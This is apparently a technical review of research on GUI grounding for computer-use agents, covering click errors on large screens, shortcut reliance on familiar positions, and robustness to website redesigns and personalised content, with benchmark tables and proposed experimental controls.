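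Choosing among the model's answers to the bordered screenshots by agreement brought 7.5 of the 11.9 points, without any cropping or zooming. So in many of the cases it got wrong, the model could find the target, but not reliably. Averaging the coordinates was worse than using a single answer, because one distant click pulls the average off the target.

MVP also raised UI-TARS-1.5-7B from 41.9% to 56.1% and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL from 55.3% to 74.0%. On OSWorld-G, a grounding benchmark with smaller 720p and 1080p screens, four models gained between 0.3 and 4.9 points. MVP needs no training, but with four crops the model must make five predictions per click. Disagreement among those predictions could also indicate that a click is unreliable.

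### Choosing a patch instead of writing digits

Another approach removes the conversion. *GUI-Actor* adds a component that scores the image tokens, and the software clicks on the token with the highest score. The software can calculate which pixels each token covers on a screen of any size, so the model doesn't have to learn pixel coordinates. But each token covers a square 28 or 32 pixels wide, and a click at its centre can miss a 10-pixel icon inside it. *Seg2Click* (2026) predicts a mask of clickable pixels instead. Using the same 3-billion-parameter base model as GUI-Actor, it scored 47.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro, 4.8 points higher.

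The model in *PixelOne* (Tian, Dong and colleagues, 2026) chooses where to click in two stages. It compares the instruction with each token, which covers 32 by 32 pixels, and picks the best match. A small second component then scores the 1,024 pixels inside that token. Both stages use a single pass through the network. The researchers first built a slower teacher that searches the screen by zooming in, then trained the fast model to match the teacher's probabilities.

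Training for the second stage compares valid pixels with their invalid neighbours one by one, instead of adding up the probability inside the target box. Ten pixels inside the box might each have a probability of 0.09, for a total of 90%, but the model would still click outside it if one pixel there had a probability of 0.10.

The largest version, PixelOne-Pro-35B, scored 72.0% on ScreenSpot-Pro and took 0.43 seconds per click on average over four benchmarks. UI-Venus-2-9B, which writes its coordinates as text, also scored 72.0% and took 0.58 seconds. A model that writes coordinates as text can therefore match one that scores patches on large screens, although these two models differ in size and training data. Scoring regions does not guarantee accuracy on large screens. GUI-Swift-4B shrinks large screenshots and divides each axis into a fixed number of intervals, so each interval covers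 more pixels on a larger screen. It scored 89.0% on ScreenSpot-v2 and 29.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro.

Tian and colleagues also break down the errors of an earlier 35-billion-parameter version. Of its 1,581 clicks on ScreenSpot-Pro, 506 landed in a token that contained no part of the target, and 185 landed in a correct token but missed the target. Nearly three quarters of its misses were in the wrong region, where finer coordinates would not have helped.

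### Zooming in

Zoom-in methods let the model choose a region first and then look for the target in an enlarged crop. *GUI-Lens* (2026) uses separate calls to the same model to propose a crop, check it and find the target. *RankGround* (2026) has a small ranking model choose the crop, so the large model runs only once. In *Your VLM Knows What to Inspect* (2026), an adaptive version of the technique raised ScreenSpot-Pro scores by 13.9 points for Qwen3-VL, 25.2 for Qwen2.5-VL and 16.1 for UI-TARS.

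If the model first chooses a crop that leaves out the target, it cannot find the target afterwards. *ScaleDiag* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) eliminated this risk by centring every crop on the known target. Suitable crops corrected 24.1% of the errors that models made on full screenshots and turned only 1.3% of their correct answers into errors. Among the corrected cases, the target typically had to fill 0.32% of the crop, or a square about 54 pixels wide in a 1280 by 720 image. Stronger zoom eventually lowered accuracy because it cut away useful context.

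These crops also put the answer near the middle of most images. A model that tends to click near the centre would succeed on those images because of that tendency, so 24.1% may overstate how much zooming alone can fix.

| Remedy | Extra cost | ScreenSpot-Pro result |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate markers (Wang and colleagues) | Retraining; at most 2.8% more image tokens | 34.6% to 37.2% |
| Subtracting the default (Tao and colleagues) | No training; 1.3 to 1.45 times the running time | 18.5% to 19.1% |
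| Scoring patches and pixels (Tian and colleagues) | New components and retraining; one pass per click | 72.0% |
| Combining views (Zhang and colleagues) | No training; three to five answers per click | 49.8% to 61.7% |
| Zooming in (*Your VLM Knows What to Inspect*) | Extra model calls | 54.8% to 68.7% |

Only the changes within a row are comparable, because the base models differ and even the same model can score differently between papers. For example, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL scores 50.8% in Liu and colleagues and 55.0% in Zhang and colleagues.

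### Unfamiliar sizes and small targets

Cropping makes the target larger relative to the picture and also returns the picture to a size common in training, so we can't tell from its success whether the problem was the target's relative size or the unfamiliar picture size. Other experiments come closer to separating these causes.

The best evidence that an unfamiliar image size hurts accuracy by itself comes from *POINTS-GUI-G*. Its developers capped training images at 2000 by 2000 pixels but set no cap during testing, and accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro suffered. Raising the training cap and shrinking the test images to the original cap both helped, and they credit the two measures with a gain of over 10 points. Shrinking the test images makes the targets smaller and removes detail, so it should have lowered the scores if small targets had been the only problem.

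In the same experiment, the model wrote coordinates as fractions of the screen's width and height, so it never had to produce an unfamiliar pixel number. The remaining possible causes are the position codes and the visual features.

Small targets are a separate source of error. *MEGA-GUI* (2025) tested UI-TARS-72B on the same 1000-pixel crops at their original size and at three times that size, and the enlargement raised its score by 2.4 points. Enlarging an image adds no detail and, if anything, moves it towards less familiar sizes, so the gain most likely came from the larger targets. Conversely, setting a browser to 70% zoom shrinks the targets without changing the screen size.

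*Learning GUI Grounding with Spatial Reasoning from Visual Feedback* (2025) studied a model that moves a cursor step by step and can correct itself. The cases that took more than one movement had smaller targets. On ScreenSpot-Pro, the screenshots in these cases were actually smaller, averaging 5.0 million pixels, compared with 5.6 million for the rest.

Comparing text with icons supports the same conclusion. Liu and colleagues report that Qwen3.5-27B found 97.6% of text targets on ScreenSpot-v2 and 82.4% on ScreenSpot-Pro, while its accuracy on icons fell from 92.8% to 50.2%. Both kinds of target come from the same collections of screenshots, so resolution alone probably doesn't explain the much steeper fall on icons. Icons are often small, but they also lack a label for the model to read, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

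These results suggest a simple way to test an agent that fails on a large monitor for two problems, which can occur together. If the agent does better when the whole screenshot is shrunk, the size was unfamiliar, and if it does better when the same crop is enlarged, the targets were too small.

### Whether newer models have solved the problem

The failures above may be limited to older models, since developers now train on larger images. Scores on ScreenSpot-Pro have risen. Tao and colleagues list 0.8% for GPT-4o and 16.5% for the original UGround. Among the current models that Tian and colleagues ran themselves, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B reached 69.6% and UI-Venus-2-9B reached 72.0%.

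However, UI-Venus-2-9B scores 96.2% on ScreenSpot-v2, so a gap of 24 points remains. Some of the gap is due to professional software and unlabelled icons. Checking whether models still benefit from extra views and crops is a more specific test, because a model that handled large screens well should gain little from them.

MVP added 10.3 points to the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, even though that model already has interleaved position codes and coordinates from 0 to 1000, both of which should ease the mapping problem. *MHVF* (2026), which collected published results in October 2026, lists GUI-Owl-1.5-8B with a zoom-in method at 80.1%, about 10 points above what Tian and colleagues measured for that model alone. The highest score in that collection is 87.9%, for GPT-5.5 with the cropping method from *GUI-Lens*, so even this combination misses about one target in eight.

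## Reliance on familiar positions and appearances

Even on a screen of ordinary size, a model may click something that only looks like the target, or click where such targets usually are. One proposed cause is shortcut learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard tests but fails when conditions change.

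"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. Every star in the training set was at the top right or bottom left, and every moon was at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When location no longer predicted the shape, its accuracy fell to chance, which showed that it had learned where the shapes were and ignored their outlines. Tests with the original arrangement could not reveal this, because location and outline both gave the right answer. Counting white pixels would have worked too, since the moons were smaller than the stars.

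Larger datasets don't necessarily stop a model from relying on familiar positions and appearances. Geirhos and colleagues point out that cows usually stand on grass in both large and small photo collections, so "grass" remains a useful cue for "cow". Interface conventions create similar cues. In *GUI-Perturbed*, Wang and colleagues describe a model that can confuse the formula bar in Google Sheets with the browser's search bar, because both are white rectangles near the top of the screen. A model that had learned to click such rectangles would find most search boxes, even if it hadn't learned what a search box does.

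### An app icon in a new place

The phone agent DigiRL seems to have learned a shortcut based on position. In *Hi-Agent*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2025) compared it with their own agent on Android in the Wild, a benchmark of phone tasks. Both agents had trained on tasks that began at the home screen. In one test, they started the tasks from the view that lists all apps, where the icons are in different places. When asked to find a good restaurant in Las Vegas, DigiRL opened Contacts instead of Chrome and then kept repeating wrong actions.

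More than 70% of the training episodes in this part of the benchmark were searches, so tapping Chrome's usual position was often the right first move. With the new starting screen, DigiRL's success rate fell from 71.9% to 27.6%, while Hi-Agent's fell from 87.9% to 83.2%. Hi-Agent first writes a subgoal such as "open Chrome", and a second model then looks for the icon.

The all-apps view also shows more icons, so position was not the only thing that changed. In addition, one agent's developers ran the comparison. Still, DigiRL's fall of 44 points suggests that it had mostly learned to tap a fixed place on the screen. Hi-Agent's much smaller fall suggests that this reliance on position depends on how an agent is built and trained.

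### The GUI-Perturbed experiment

Wang and colleagues tested three models for similar tendencies, using their 390 sets of matched web screens. Each set has four versions of a screen: the original, one zoomed out, one restyled and reordered, and one with text shrunk to 80% of its usual size, but never below 11 pixels.

Every version came with two instructions. A direct instruction names the target, as in "Click on 'Submit' button". A relational instruction gives the target's position relative to the nearest clickable element, as in "Click on the button above 'Email'". Each model answered with and without writing out its reasoning first, for a total of 6,240 predictions per model.

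UI-TARS-1.5-7B is Qwen2.5-VL-7B with further training on interfaces, and GTA1-7B is UI-TARS-1.5-7B with reinforcement learning added, so the differences between the three models come from the later training. The table gives their accuracy in percent, averaged over the two reasoning modes.

| Model | Direct, original | Direct, 70% zoom | Relational, original | Relational, 70% zoom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
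| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.9 | 83.6 | 45.0 | 40.1 |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 91.0 | 84.9 | 35.0 | 29.6 |
| GTA1-7B | 92.8 | 89.2 | 65.8 | 57.8 |

Zooming out lowered scores by 3.3 to 7.9 points. The next table shows the total effect of each visual change across all three models. Each row covers 4,680 pairs of predictions, and the 12 significance tests are run separately, one for each combination of model, instruction type and reasoning mode.

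| Change | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Net drop (points) | Flip rate | Significant tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% zoom | 485 | 241 | 5.2 | 15.5% | 9 of 12 |
| New style and button order | 378 | 320 | 1.2 | 14.9% | 1 of 12 |
| Smaller text | 267 | 233 | 0.7 | 10.7% | 0 of 12 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have memorised absolute positions at a fixed scale instead of learning how elements relate to each other. If so, zooming out moves the elements away from the memorised positions. They add that light fine-tuning on altered pages did not remove the weakness.

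### Memorised positions or smaller targets

Zooming out also shrinks the targets, here to 49% of their original area, and can bring more buttons into view. These changes alone may explain the drop.

Wang and colleagues report some clicks on whatever element had taken the target's old position. These clicks would be good evidence of memorised positions, but the paper gives no count of them. Some clicks on familiar spots could also come from a tendency to click a fixed default location, which Tao and colleagues traced to weak position encodings.

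Accuracy did not drop significantly on the pages with smaller text, but this does not rule out small targets as an explanation, because the change was much milder than the zoom. A 14-pixel font shrank to 11.2 pixels and a 12-pixel font only to 11, while the layout stayed largely intact. Accuracy also hardly fell on the reordered pages, which moved some buttons without shrinking the whole page. This counts against memorised positions, although a button that swaps places with its neighbour may not move far.

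Some further controls could separate the two explanations.

| Control | If the model memorised positions | If the targets were too small |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom in to 130% | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds or rises |
| Push the page down with a blank banner | Accuracy falls | Accuracy holds |
| Shrink the target but keep its centre in place | Accuracy holds | Accuracy falls |
| Score the zoomed clicks against boxes of the original size | The drop remains | Most of the drop disappears |
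| Record where the missed clicks land | Many at the old position | Many just outside the new box |

The last two controls need only the coordinates of the clicks already made. The larger boxes would have to be centred on the targets' new positions, and some clicks on neighbouring buttons would count as correct. Some misses will land on an old position by chance, so researchers would need to compare the number that do with the number of clicks that land there when the target was never in that place. Both explanations may be partly right, in which case the misses would fall into two groups.

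The zoomed-in test should include only targets that remain visible in both versions of the page, because enlarging it pushes some targets off the screen.

*GUI-Primitives* directly tests how well a model can score from learned patterns, without seeing the correct screenshot. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B received the usual instructions with a blank image, it hit the target 6.5% of the time, compared with 22.0% with the correct screenshot. With a screenshot from a different question about the same kind of spatial relation, it scored 14.8%.

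These figures show that part of a benchmark score can come from typical positions alone. The figures probably overstate how much typical positions help on real software. A program generated 704 of the 994 test items using a fixed layout language, so the right place to click on one screenshot may often be close to the right place on another.

### What a redesign does

Wang and colleagues argue that an agent that relies on such visual habits is "one redesign away from failure", but their own results offer limited support for this. Restyling pages with new colours, borders and button orders lowered average accuracy by only 1.2 points.

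Accuracy changed slightly after restyling. With direct instructions, all three models lost 1.3 to 2.8 points. With relational instructions, the changes ranged from a gain of 0.3 points to a loss of 1.0. The only significant drop was for Qwen2.5-VL with direct instructions (p < 0.01). If restyling had no effect and the 12 tests were independent, at least one p-value below 0.01 would still occur about 11% of the time.

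The small average drop is less surprising because a direct instruction contains the target's name, and the label moves with the button. A model that can read "Submit" doesn't need to remember the button's colour or position. Reviewers also discarded pages where a change made the instruction ambiguous or the page extremely unrealistic, so the test leaves out some of the redesigns that would be hardest to handle.

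Individual predictions were much less stable than the average. Of the about 3,250 predictions that the models got right on the original pages, 378 (12%) became wrong after restyling. These failures matter more than the average to a company that uses an agent to press the same button every morning, because the company doesn't benefit when a redesign fixes a click on a page it never uses.

However, some of the 378 predictions might also have changed if the model had been run again on the original pages. The paper reports no flip rate for two runs on the same screens. It evaluates UI-TARS-1.5 twice, and the zoom broke 169 predictions and repaired 79 in one evaluation, and broke 162 and repaired 76 in the other. The totals are fairly stable, but they don't show whether the same predictions changed each time.

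In the earlier border experiment with GTA1-7B, a similar share of outcomes flipped without a loss of accuracy. This suggests that almost any small change can cause flips. However, those screenshots came from professional software and were harder, so the similarity may be a coincidence.

### When the instruction names a neighbour

In *GUI-Perturbed*, accuracy fell most on unaltered pages, when a relational instruction replaced a direct one. The drop was 27.1 points for GTA1, 41.9 for Qwen2.5-VL and 56.0 for UI-TARS-1.5. Written reasoning reduced the gap for UI-TARS-1.5 from 63.3 to 48.7 points, but it made GTA1 worse under every condition.

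These falls show how much the models depend on being given the target's name. Because the screenshots were identical, the results don't cover changes to an interface. Wang and colleagues attribute the falls to weak spatial reasoning, meaning that the models cannot work out which button is above "Email". But a model could also fail because it can't find the candidate buttons.

*GUI-Primitives* tries to separate these causes. Each pair of questions uses the same screenshot and landmark but changes the relation, for example from "left of" to "right of", so that the correct answer switches from one of two candidate elements to the other. Across 19 models and seven kinds of relation, between 60% and 92% of clicks hit neither candidate. Clicks that did hit a candidate hit the correct one 82% to 90% of the time for left and right, above and below, nearest and farthest, and order in a list, but were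 close to chance for "inside" and "outside" and for "visible" and "hidden". *GUI-Primitives* concludes that most failures come from not finding the candidates.

They also marked the two candidates on the screenshot, so that the model only had to name the right mark. GPT-5 improved from 30% to 87%, which fits their conclusion well. Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved from 22% to 57%, but guessing between two marks would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached only 40%. Naming a mark can itself cause errors, since Qwen's accuracy on list order fell by 32 points from 81%. Even so, the 57% result gives little reason to think that Qwen2.5-VL, the base of all three models in *GUI-Perturbed*, handles spatial relations well once it has found the elements.

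A third possibility is that the model clicks the landmark. The instruction "Click on the button above 'Email'" names only one element on the screen, and it is the wrong one to click. A model trained mostly on instructions that name their targets might click "Email" anyway, which would also be a shortcut, but one based on words. *GUI-Primitives* counts such a click among those that hit neither candidate, so its main result cannot distinguish a model that found nothing from one that clicked the landmark, but a separate count of landmark clicks would.

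The two studies also found different directional biases. The models in *GUI-Perturbed* did better when the target was to the right of the landmark than when it was to the left or above. In *GUI-Primitives*, clicks hit one of the candidates 2.7 times as often when the target was the left one. If all these models had learned the same general preference for one side of the screen, the results should match. The studies used different models and pages, so the bias may depend on either.

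### Kinds of wrong click

Wang and colleagues also examined individual failures and sorted them into eight kinds.

| Category | Error | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | Right element, wrong part of it | A click in the wrong area of a "Done" button |
| Spatial | Right element, invented coordinates | The model describes where "Notifications" is in the sidebar but clicks elsewhere |
| Spatial | Wrong direction | It clicks a link to the right of "Side effects" instead of the left |
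| Semantic | Invented goal | Told to click a button above a date, it decides to save an activity as a favourite |
| Semantic | Misread instruction | Told to click "Egypt", it chooses the arrow beside the word |
| Semantic | Matching text only | It clicks the label "First Name" instead of the box below |
| Visual | Confusion by shape, colour or position | It takes a pale button for a search box |
| Reasoning | Misleading reasoning | It writes that a Verizon image is at the bottom, then clicks an unrelated image there |

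The visual error most closely resembles the "white rectangle" shortcut. Clicking matching text is also a shortcut, since the words in the instruction usually appear on the target. Several of the other errors have different causes. For example, a model that describes the right element but then writes the wrong coordinates has recognised the target, so teaching it what the element does would not help.

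*AutoGUI-v2* (2026) describes the same mismatch in a larger model. Its developers inspected 30 cases in which Gemini-2.5-Pro-Thinking had to find an element from a description of its function. The model could identify the target in its written reasoning, but then made long, useless calculations and gave the wrong coordinates. The developers attributed 90% of the cases to faulty reasoning and 10% to a misunderstanding of the function.

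Wang and colleagues call spatial failures the most common category but give no counts for the eight kinds of failure. Their examples therefore show that shortcuts occur, but not how many of the wrong clicks they cause.

### Crowded desktops and covered buttons

A desktop full of overlapping windows should confuse models that depend heavily on familiar screens, because most public training screenshots show one window at a time. *WinDeskGround* (Zhao, Chen and Wang, 2026) tested this by pasting real screenshots of Windows programs onto a 2560 by 1440 pixel desktop. The researchers could vary the number of windows, how much of the target the others covered, and how closely the others resembled it. The collection has 585 window screenshots and 1,356 instructions.

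Crowding alone did little harm. UGround-7B, UI-TARS-1.5-7B and InfiGUI-G1-7B scored between 70% and 80% as the number of windows rose to 12. Windows with similar elements also had little effect, but Zhao and colleagues always placed them behind the target's window, which made that test easier.

Covering the target had a much larger effect. The same three models scored over 75% when the target was fully visible and under 20% when only 30% to 50% of it was visible. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the models rely on seeing the whole element. In one case, another window partly covered a "Paste" option in a menu. People could still recognise the option from half its icon and some of its letters, but UGround clicked a similar, fully visible icon elsewhere.

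A second experiment combined all three difficulties. The table gives the accuracy of InfiGUI, which did best at the fourth level, and the results of two human checks of the test items.

| Level | Windows | Target visible | InfiGUI accuracy | Correct target boxes | More than one valid target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4–6 | 80–90% | 61.6% | 98.4% | 7.2% |
| 3 | 6–9 | 70–80% | 44.9% | 97.4% | 9.4% |
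| 4 | 8–12 | 50–70% | 21.4% | 91.6% | 11.6% |
| 5 | 10–15 | 30–50% | 10–11% | 79.6% | 15.4% |

Errors in the test items make the scores at the highest level too low. But they can't explain most of the drop, because accuracy was already down to 21.4% at level 4, where over 90% of the boxes were correct.

The fall is less clearly a sign of reliance on familiar appearance, because a covered button is unfamiliar but also gives the model less to see. Zhao and colleagues kept at least 30% of each target visible because people also had trouble recognising elements below that level. They don't report human accuracy for targets that are 30% to 50% visible, so it is unknown how much the missing information alone lowers accuracy. A useful test would be to remove the same amount of detail in another way, such as by blurring part of the button, and check whether models fail equally often.

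The benchmark also tests a single click on a still screenshot, so the model cannot first bring a partly covered menu to the front. A person would normally do that, and an agent could do the same during a real task.

### Choosing among acceptable items

Position and appearance can also influence an agent when several answers are acceptable. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, studied this on saved pages from Amazon, eBay, Booking, Expedia and the news site NPR. They changed the appearance or position of the first item in each list, such as a laptop or hotel, without changing its text. Four agents then scrolled through each page and chose an item, with 50 trials for each version.

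The table shows how often each agent chose the altered item, averaged over the pages, with the highest and lowest of the 48 versions.

| Agent | Original | Highest | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS 7B | 25.6% | 40.9%, larger text | 6.0%, moved to the sidebar |
| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 36.4% | 49.6%, orange background | 5.5%, moved to the sidebar |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 32.0% | 68.0%, item enlarged 1.5 times | 6.0%, item's picture slightly blurred |
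| GLM-4.1V-9B | 28.0% | 77.0%, green background | 3.0%, moved to the end of the list |

On average, a coloured background raised the rate by 11.7 percentage points. Yu and colleagues conclude that background colour, size, position and the sharpness of the whole item have strong effects, while fonts, text colour and the sharpness of the picture matter little. But in the table, font changes gave UI-TARS its five highest rates, and a slight blur of the picture gave Qwen3-VL its lowest. Colour did not always attract clicks, and one purple background reduced GLM's rate to 6%. The highest and lowest of the 48 results are also partly due to luck, so they will be more extreme than the true effects.

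Moving an item down the page usually made agents choose it less often. On Booking, for example, the share of UI-TARS's clicks that went to one hotel fell from 18% to zero when the hotel moved from the top to the middle. The agent may have chosen another item before it reached the hotel, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a preference for items at the top. When the altered item came last, UI-TARS mentioned it in its reasoning in 28.6% of trials, compared with 55.6% on the original pages.

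Wang and colleagues cite this study to support their view that agents depend on irrelevant visual properties, but the support is indirect because choosing a different hotel is not a wrong click. Yu and colleagues also found that blurring a whole item reduced clicks far more consistently than blurring only its picture, which suggests that the agents relied heavily on the text.

Similar preferences appear outside web pages. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) asked models to pick an arrow at random from several layouts, and they systematically favoured arrows that pointed right or up. In other pictures, models tended to choose objects in the centre, on the right or at the top. No answer in these tests was better than another, so these preferences could decide the choice. An instruction such as "book a hotel in San Francisco" similarly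 gives an agent little basis for choosing between hotels, whereas a price limit or a required feature adds a criterion.

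## New software versions, other users' screens and unfamiliar applications

Experimenters made most of the changes described so far, and some of the altered pages looked like no real website. Interfaces also change in ordinary use, because companies redesign their software, users fill it with different content, and new programs appear. An agent may encounter such a difference every time it runs. A redesign can also change the steps a task requires, in which case the agent has to work out the new steps as well as find the right button.

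### Six versions of three websites

Archived web pages are a poor test of how agents cope with redesigns, because an agent that clicks beyond the recorded pages gets an error. For *TIMEWARP*, Ishmam and Marino (2026) therefore built three working websites (an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop), each with six interfaces. Versions 1 to 5 imitate successive eras of web design, from around 2000 to the 2020s, and version 6 is a minimal design. The articles, products and tasks are the same in all six. In one task, the agent has to find how many sound bars the shop sells for under $150.

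The versions differ in structure as well as style. The oldest encyclopedia has its search box at the bottom of the page and no table of contents for long articles. Older shops put product details on separate pages, while newer ones put them in tabs. The plainest shop has about 4 interactive elements per page and the busiest has 35.

Ishmam and Marino tested open models with 4 to 12 billion parameters on 103 goals, three times per version. Each model received one of four inputs: the page's HTML, its accessibility tree, a plain screenshot, or a screenshot with a numbered mark on each element. The table shows the success rates of two of the vision-language models without extra training.

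| Model | Input | Average (%) | Worst version (%) | Best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | HTML | 24.3 | 20.4 | 27.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Accessibility tree | 23.0 | 19.4 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Marked screenshot | 11.9 | 2.6 | 21.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Plain screenshot | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | HTML | 15.3 | 12.6 | 19.7 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Accessibility tree | 18.3 | 15.2 | 21.7 |
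| Gemma-3-12B | Marked screenshot | 11.0 | 7.4 | 14.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | Plain screenshot | 8.8 | 8.1 | 10.7 |

Ishmam and Marino conclude that agents using visual input are more vulnerable to redesigns than those reading text. Qwen3-VL-8B's success rate varied by 18.8 points across versions with marked screenshots and by 7.4 with HTML. The "thinking" version of Qwen3-VL-8B followed the same pattern, but Gemma's two ranges were almost equal, at 7.4 and 7.2 points. The evidence therefore comes mainly from one family of models.

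The results for plain screenshots are weak evidence about agents that click on pixels. In this benchmark an agent clicks by naming an element's number, and a plain screenshot shows no numbers, which probably explains many of the failures. Qwen's scores with plain screenshots varied little because they were close to zero. The tasks also favour text, since visual information is necessary or helpful for only 59 of the benchmark's 231 goals.

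People succeeded at 97.1% of the test tasks on every version, so the redesigns did not make the tasks impossible. The rates are identical partly because participants first tried each task on one randomly chosen version, then retried only the failed tasks and some of the harder ones on all six.

### A search box behind an icon

The news site's version 5, modelled on a design from 2024, hides the search box behind an icon. On an older version, an agent that wants to find an article types its query into the box and presses Enter. On version 5 it has to:

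1. click the search icon,
2. find the box that has appeared,
3. type the query and press Enter.

The search control looks different and has moved, and the procedure for using it has changed too. An agent could fail to recognise the icon, or recognise it and try to type into it straight away. Better coordinates wouldn't help with either mistake. This is still a covariate shift, because the new screen shows an icon where the old one showed a box.

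Ishmam and Marino trained three language models to imitate actions recorded on version 6 alone. On average, the models completed about 5% of the news tasks on version 5, compared with over 20% on the other versions. They read the accessibility tree rather than screenshots, so poor visual grounding can't explain the low score on version 5.

However, the icon may account for only part of the drop. Pages in version 5 have about 63 interactive elements on average, compared with 19 in version 6. Ishmam and Marino report that the icon often causes errors but do not count them. Testing the 2024 design with an ordinary search box would show how much the extra click matters.

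### Training on plans instead of recorded clicks

When a news site moves its search box behind an icon, the actions recorded from someone using the old version no longer work, but a plan such as "search for the first article and note the number of casualties" still applies. Ishmam and Marino base their training method, TimeTraj, on this difference.

Language models draft a plan from the goal and the correct answer. A person corrects it on one version of the site and adds checkpoints. This took 27 seconds per goal on average, compared with almost two minutes for recording the actions by hand. GPT-5 then follows the plan on all six versions, which it did successfully in 757 of 768 cases, and the software keeps the successful attempts. Finally, a smaller model learns to reproduce GPT-5's actions and its written reasoning, plans and notes.

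Training on all six versions raised the success rate of Qwen3-4B, a language model that reads the accessibility tree, from 20.4% to 37.7%. Llama-3.1-8B improved from 0.7% to 27.0%, but the thinking version of Qwen3-4B fell slightly, from 28.8% to 27.4%. Training Qwen3-4B on only the actions from the same six versions, without the written reasoning, plans and notes, lowered its success rate from 20.4% to 18.5%.

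A separate experiment held out some versions. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rate (%) after training with the full method on different versions.

| Trained on | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 22.0 | 18.4 | 19.4 | 20.7 | 18.8 | 23.0 |
| Version 1 | 23.0 | 19.1 | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.7 | 12.9 |
| Version 5 | 13.6 | 18.8 | 15.5 | 16.8 | 20.1 | 17.8 |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7 | 30.4 | 31.7 | 31.3 | 31.0 | 29.7 |

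Training on version 1 alone hardly helped on version 1 and made the model worse on versions 3 to 6. Its score on version 5 fell to about half that of the untrained model. Training on five versions improved scores on all five and on version 6, which the model had not seen. But the five versions also supplied about five times as many examples, so the improvement could have come from the variety of versions, the number of examples, or both. The same training did not help the thinking variant of Qwen3-4B on version 6, where it scored 27.9% with the training and 29.5% without it.

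Ishmam and Marino offer a mathematical reason why variety should matter. Suppose a developer trains on k randomly chosen versions with M examples from each. With probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss on a new version is at most

training loss + B√(C / 2kM) + B√(C / 2k), where C = log(4N / δ).

B is the largest possible loss on one example, and N is the number of different models that training could produce. More examples from the same version reduce only the middle term, whereas more versions reduce both square roots.

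This explains the direction of the effect but can't predict its size. For a model with 4 billion parameters of 16 bits each, C is about 44 billion. The last term then exceeds B, the largest possible loss, unless the developer has more than 20 billion versions. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the constants are very large.

They also counted a goal as flipped if the model solved it on at least one version and failed it on another. The full training reduced the flip rate of Qwen3-4B from 75.3% to 63.8%. They take a flip as a sign that the version caused the failure, but luck produces flips too. Six independent attempts, each with a 20.4% chance of success, include both successes and failures about 75% of the time.

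The method was used to train only models that read text, so its effect on screenshot agents is unknown. It also did not solve the problem of keeping an agent up to date. When Ishmam and Marino trained a model on version 6 and then on version 1, its performance on version 6 dropped. A company whose customers run different versions of a program would therefore have to keep testing its agent on the old versions.

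### The same request on ten people's phones

Two people with the same version of an app still see different screens, because their chats, orders and recommendations differ. In *Can Agents Work for Everyone?*, Park, Shim and Gong (2026) built a test called PAIR to measure how these differences affect an agent. They filled ten simulated phone apps, including Reddit, Spotify and WeChat, with content to match ten user profiles.

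The software gives each candidate item, such as a song or a post, a relevance score. An item that exactly matches one of the user's preferences scores 1. Any other item's score is its similarity in meaning to the closest preference. The best-scoring items fill the user's lists, most of which contain 20 entries in shuffled order.

Each app has three tasks, such as opening a post in the home feed. The target is either common (the same item for all ten users) or personal (from the user's own content). The instruction either gives the item's visible label or describes the item, for example as "a gardening post seeking flower ideas". These combinations give 120 task conditions per user.

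The table shows results for six agents that work from screenshots. The last two columns give each agent's success rate on the intermediate steps it reached. Shared steps involve content that looks the same for everyone, such as menu buttons, and personal steps involve content that varies between users.

| Agent | Tasks completed (%) | Conditions completed for all ten users (%) | Shared steps (%) | Personal steps (%) |
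|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 48.5 | 22.5 | 79.7 | 65.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 47.6 | 19.2 | 79.3 | 67.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5 | 22.5 | 74.6 | 67.6 |
| AutoGLM-Phone-9B | 53.7 | 21.7 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| MAI-UI-8B | 53.4 | 25.8 | 86.2 | 71.0 |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-8B | 49.5 | 16.7 | 77.4 | 69.1 |

An agent with an overall success rate of about 50% succeeded for every user in only 17% to 26% of the conditions. If outcomes did not vary by user or by chance, the two rates would be equal.

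Some of the gap may still be random variation. An agent with a 90% chance of success for each user would succeed for all ten users only 35% of the time, even if their screens were equally easy. Park and colleagues eliminated sampling randomness by always taking the model's most likely output, but they report no repeated runs for the same user.

Average success rates ranged from 43.8% to 53.1% across users. For common targets, where the instruction and the item are the same for every user, the range was 6.9 points. Each user's rate on these targets comes from 360 runs. If those runs were independent and equally hard, chance alone would produce a range of about 8 points among ten users. The tasks were not equally hard, which lowers that estimate, but the 6.9-point range is still weak evidence that some users' screens are harder than others. The range for personal targets was 13.6 points, but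 each user's agent was looking for a different item.

### Choosing among similar items

All six agents did worse on personal steps than on shared ones, by 7.0 to 15.4 points. Park and colleagues conclude that content specific to a user makes progress harder. But a shared step is often a tap on a fixed menu button, while a personal step usually means finding one entry in a long list. Testing agents on a list of 20 entries that is the same for every user would show how much of the difference comes from the list itself.

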